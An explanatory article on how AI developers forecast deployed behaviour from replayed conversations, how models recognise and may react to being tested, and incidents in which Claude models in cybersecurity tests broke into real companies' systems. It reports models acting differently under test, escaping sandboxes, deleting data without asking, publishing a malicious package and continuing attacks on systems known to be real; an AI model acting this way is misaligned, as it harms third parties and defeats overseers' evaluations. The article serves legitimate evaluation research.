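OpenAI has included forecasts from replays in several of its system cards, the safety testing reports it publishes with new models. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's answers would comply with its harassment policy, which is about 47 violations per 100,000 answers. Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4. For harassment, the first forecast was closer than the 36.5 they got in April with the more realistic replays.

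OpenAI never properly checked its next forecasts against reality, because it didn't keep its measurements fixed between the fourth step and the fifth. In April, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast harassment in 56 of every 100,000 answers and described the method as experimental, with sometimes significant biases. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the method had changed too much for a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's real rates. OpenAI promised to prioritize such checks in future cards.

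The July harassment forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000, less than a sixth of the April forecast for GPT-5.5. But replays of both models with the new method showed no significant difference in harassment, so most of the apparent fall probably comes from the change in how OpenAI measured it.

OpenAI compared replays of GPT-5.6 Sol with replays of GPT-5.5, which removes some of the bias they share. It forecast that the new model would produce about as much disallowed content overall, with 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer unsafe answers on mental health, and would misrepresent its work about 30% less often. OpenAI counted a change as significant if one that large would occur by chance less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for the number of categories. With 20 categories, about two would pass this test even if nothing had changed.

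The new method reproduced GPT-5.5's real rates fairly well, with a median error of 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misalignment. This shows that the test environment had become realistic. The forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol could still be wrong, because users may have sent that model different requests.

OpenAI did report an outcome for its own employees' coding tasks. The replays indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI monitored internal use of the model, it found increases of similar size. This result is encouraging, but some of the replayed tasks came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the prediction easier than it would have been with GPT-5.5's tasks alone.

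OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) described a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged seriously objectionable actions 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference this large would be very unlikely if the two models were equally prone to such actions, and it persisted when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned being tested. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often. The simulated tools were also less convincing than in the original study, since a GPT-5.6 Sol judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI regards the results as evidence mainly about its internal use, because customers may give the model different tasks.

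### What old conversations leave out

Like any test on a random sample, a replay will usually miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has a 90% chance of containing no example of it. OpenAI puts the practical limit in its own experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. To find rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, as in importance sampling.

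More replays don't help if the dangerous requests are missing from the old conversations. People ask a model for things they think it can do, so conversations with an older model contain few tasks that only its successor could attempt. The model that escaped its sandbox to post on GitHub was working on the kind of very long task that earlier models would have given up on.

Astra's results show how much the choice of tasks can matter. In the replay of ordinary coding work, the monitor flagged 0.063% of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered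 that the setting might be simulated, so the 12% may not carry over to real systems. Still, OpenAI could not have discovered this behaviour using only tasks that lacked a similar situation.

A replay can be misleading about jailbreaks even when the old conversations contain many of them. Suppose 50 in every 100,000 messages use a jailbreak that worked on the old model, and the new model refuses them all. The forecast would be zero, but if users soon found a replacement and used it as often, the actual rate would return to 50 in 100,000. The replay ends after one answer, so it doesn't include users' later attempts.

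Attackers may also be underrepresented in the sample. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all API traffic. Somebody who wants help with a crime has good reason to turn off data sharing, and automated searches for jailbreaks usually go through the API.

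## When the model can tell a test from real use

A developer can correct for many differences between testing and use by adding the kinds of prompt that the test left out. This works less well when the model behaves differently if it sees signs of a test, because the added prompts may contain the same signs. The model will probably behave better in the test than in real use, because developers train models to do well under the conditions in which they check them.

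Researchers call a model's ability or tendency to recognise tests *evaluation awareness*. The term covers several things that can occur separately. A model may be able to classify a transcript as a test when asked. It may mention in its written reasoning that it could be in a test. It may also behave differently because it recognises the test, whether or not it mentions this. Only a change in behaviour makes a test result unrepresentative, but this is also the hardest to measure.

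### Measurements of GPT-5.2

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. A separate run of GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts of the model's work and judged whether each came from real use or a test. An AI monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, such as a test of whether it would deceive or sabotage its developers. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how somebody would check or grade the work.

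| Transcripts | Detector says "test" | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays of real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests (alignment) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests (alignment) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.9% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |
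| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.8% |

The detector recognised nearly every test. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or seeking help with school assignments.

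A high detection rate doesn't show that the model behaved differently. Williams and colleagues asked the detector directly whether the task was a test, but they didn't ask the model that did the task, and it may not have made that distinction unprompted. Even if it had, recognising a competition problem wouldn't obviously change how a model solves it.

The detection rate shows how little the tests reveal about behaviour in settings that look real. The detector appears to have labelled only one of about 10,000 scheming-test transcripts as real use. If GPT-5.2 behaved worse whenever a setting looked real to it, only about one transcript could have shown the problem.

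The figure of 26.8% for stated awareness depends heavily on one test, "Sabotage safety eval", which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts and had a rate of 43.7%. If the task itself involves a safety evaluation, as its name suggests, it is hardly surprising that the model's reasoning mentions evaluations. Across the other 14 scheming tests, the rate was about 1.8%, and eight had no cases. Still, 1.8% is about 100 times the rate in real use.

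The monitors also rated how much the model's stated awareness of being tested influenced its decisions. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 1.14 in the scheming tests, 0.05 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.0006 in real use. These ratings suggest that the model sometimes acted on its suspicion, but they can't show what the model would have done without that suspicion.

Replays came within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three measures, which is a good reason to use them. However, the detector had to separate real use from tests in general. A detector designed to look for signs of replays might be better at telling them from real use.

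### Awareness that models don't state

A model may have recognised a test even if a developer finds no mention of one in its reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats stated awareness as a lower bound on actual awareness, because the search can miss mentions and models probably don't always state what they have recognised. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested and did not always state it.

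Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared stated awareness with internal activations in six open-weight models. They took 16 pairs of prompts from earlier research. In each pair, one prompt said the model was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activations between the two versions as a scale from test-like to real, then scored prompts from WildChat and from a test of honesty on it. At the best layer of each model, a random WildChat prompt scored as more real than a random test prompt over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

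The models rarely mentioned being tested, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty test contained no sign of awareness that it was a test. How test-like a prompt looked in a model's activations also poorly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no better than for a random direction in the activations.

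This is weaker evidence of hidden awareness than it may seem, because the score ranks prompts correctly only a little over 70% of the time. A score that inaccurate would correlate poorly with stated awareness even if models stated everything they recognised. WildChat prompts also differ from honesty tests in subject and style, so the score may partly reflect those differences. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the test-like end of the scale, several models mentioned tests more often, so the scale does capture something relevant. In the two models whose training they could follow, the distinction was already present before the developers trained them as assistants, so developers can't assume that it comes only from safety training.

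### Does awareness change behaviour?

Some testers already distrust their results because of a model's stated awareness of being tested. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic on its decision not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios, including opportunities for blackmail and murder. The model had often recognised all three basic scenarios as tests, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to reflect what it would do in real use. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model for a similar reason. Both decisions were sensible, but they don't show whether awareness had made the models behave better.

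Researchers can build a model whose awareness of being tested plainly changes its output. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that produces a marker more often when its system prompt says the scenario is an evaluation, and almost never when the prompt says it is not. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, possibly because a developer can also evaluate a deployed model. The experiment shows that awareness can control behaviour, but not how often it does so in ordinary models.

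*SayDo* (2026) tests models that control robots, none of which were built to study test awareness. On hazardous tasks, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect a test. If suspicion caused these differences, tests in simulation would underestimate how often robots act unsafely in real use.

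The most blatant hazards may both look like tests and be easier to refuse. If so, a model's suspicion that it is being tested would correlate with safe behaviour without causing it. *SayDo* finds that this suspicion has no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that the correct response might be to refuse. It then guessed that the test required it to pour the liquid, and poured it. Awareness made no difference to the outcome there, and it could make a model behave worse if the model misjudges what the test rewards.

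#### Suppressing awareness

A better way to find the cause is to suppress the activations associated with awareness of being tested and run the same test again. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this sometimes made misaligned actions more likely in scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of a similar experiment on that model, in which suppressing awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse, but had limited effects on other tests.

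One interpretation Anthropic gives is that Opus 4.6 may be more likely to help with misuse in deployment than its test results suggest. The other is that reasoning about whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users and the original test results would stand. thezvi thinks it should not be very hard to find out which is right.

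The experiment may also underestimate the effect. Suppression made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often but reduced unstated awareness less. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, changing the activations altered behaviour less than changing the prompt did. A small change in behaviour could therefore mean that awareness matters little, or that suppression removed only some of it. The same uncertainty applies to the conclusion in Anthropic's June 2026 safety report on Claude Sonnet 5 that awareness had so far shown "only modest behavioral effects".

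#### Claude Mythos 5.2

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. On Anthropic's scale, a score of 6 means the model's internal activations connect its awareness to a concrete choice. The 43% is therefore meant to count transcripts in which awareness affected what the model did, but cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

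Even without that information, a rough calculation can limit the effect. Let *m* be the measured rate of misbehaviour and *a* the share of test runs in which awareness prevents all misbehaviour. If the runs are otherwise alike, the rate without awareness would be

*m*/(1 − *a*).

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. If awareness of being tested prevented misbehaviour in 43% of the scenarios, the rate without that awareness would be about 5.4% (3.1%/0.57). To explain the whole improvement, awareness would have had to prevent misbehaviour in 92% of them.

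The improvement is therefore probably real, but the calculation has weaknesses. The 43% comes from different tests, and the internal measurements may miss some of the model's awareness that it is being tested. The runs may also differ from one another, and if the scenarios that most tempt a model are also the easiest to recognise, the correction should be larger. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic thinks the model's suspicion makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Anthropic had already listed the possibility that awareness is more common than it believes in its *Risk Report* (August 2026).

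A developer could instead try to train a model to behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test. Anthropic asks this of Claude in the document that describes how Claude should behave. If the training worked, the model's awareness of a test would not distort the results, but to check whether it worked, the developer would have to compare the model's behaviour in recognised tests with its behaviour in settings it takes to be real.

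### A test has to be safe

Developers can remove accidental signs of a test, such as a telltale file name, but it's harder to remove the difference in how much damage the model could do. When developers test a model they don't yet trust, they have to limit that damage. They can't limit a useful deployment as much, because an agent that can repair a company's live systems can also break them. Safety researchers call this difference the *safe-to-dangerous shift*. A sufficiently capable model could in principle recognise even the most realistic test by working out that its actions can't do serious harm.

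The shift also makes awareness hard to measure. A developer would need to observe a new model in deployment to find out how well it distinguishes tests from deployment, but the developer is running the tests to decide whether deployment is safe. The developer could build an imitation deployment and see whether the model tells it apart from an ordinary test. But a model that recognised both as tests might behave the same way in each, just as a model that recognised neither might. Measurements of internal activations or written reasoning have the same problem, because the developer would need data from the new model's deployment to check their accuracy.

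The argument is much stronger for an agent that can check whether its commands have real effects than for a chatbot. If a chatbot writes an insult in a replayed conversation, the insult is harmless only because no user reads it, and the conversation may contain no sign of that.

One reply is that a difference matters only if the model can notice it, and present models may be too limited to recognise a well-made imitation. The GPT-5.2 results are evidence against this for conventional tests, because the detector recognised them almost every time. The reply is more plausible for replays, and developers can keep making tests more realistic with real conversations and convincing simulated tools. But a developer that judges realism with an older model may miss signs that a more capable model would notice.

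#### Human testers as a limit

Another proposal is to test whether skilled people can tell tests from imitation deployments. The researchers would put a trusted red team into a mixture of both. In the imitation deployments, the team could use the internet, run code and submit jobs to real computers, which an untrusted model couldn't safely be allowed to do. If the team can't tell the two settings apart, a model with no more than expert human ability probably can't either.

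Models can sometimes infer more from a piece of text than people can, so the proposal's second step is to train a classifier, built from the model itself, on labelled transcripts of the team's work. This uses the model's ability to interpret evidence without letting it act. There is still a gap, because the model might use an early clue to decide where to look next, whereas the classifier receives only what the humans chose to explore.

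The limit can also be too cautious, because people may recognise a test that would fool the model. They notice how long a reply takes and know about recent events that the model has never learned of. Developers could therefore spend money on realism they don't need. The exercise is also expensive, since it may require experts in the field being tested. A classifier trained only on the opening prompts is much cheaper and can expose an obviously artificial test, though it shows little about what a model could discover by exploring.

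Scale is a problem here too. Suppose one real deployment in 1,000 contains something no test could imitate. A red team that works through 100 deployment settings has a 90% chance of never seeing such a case, but a million deployments would contain about 1,000 such cases. Proponents of this approach don't claim it would work for models far beyond human ability or could rule out every kind of hidden misbehaviour.

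### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

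The models were working on capture-the-flag exercises, in which they have to break into a machine and find hidden information. Anthropic told them in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment. Fortune (2026) wrote that the models "broke out" of the test environment. According to Anthropic, the models used a connection that was already open and did not deliberately try to escape.

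The three models interpreted the setting differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs, its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real. In two of them it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise, and in none did it stop. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's data.
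- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. Its reasoning had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that the setting was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. In about an hour, the package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company.
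- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It treated the targets as simulated until it found that the system had no connection to the exercise, and then it stopped.

Mythos 5 mistook real systems for a test, which is the opposite of the mistake testers usually worry about. This could be dangerous after release if a model is less careful when it thinks nothing is at stake. Opus 4.7 realised that its target was real but continued, so recognising a real system isn't always enough to make a model stop.

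Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description is fair for the open connection and the false prompt, but less fair for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 carried on. Anthropic itself says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were not ideal behaviour. The newest model behaved best, which could indicate progress, but Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

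Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. In October, its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some involved US government sites, but Anthropic considered them significantly less severe than the earlier incidents.

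Anthropic plans stricter checks and closer monitoring of its test environments. It thinks a prompt stating clearly which systems were off limits would probably have prevented the incidents. Deciding whether to allow internet access at all is harder, because cutting it off makes a test safer but less like the work agents do after release. Anthropic wants developers to discuss how to weigh safety against realism.
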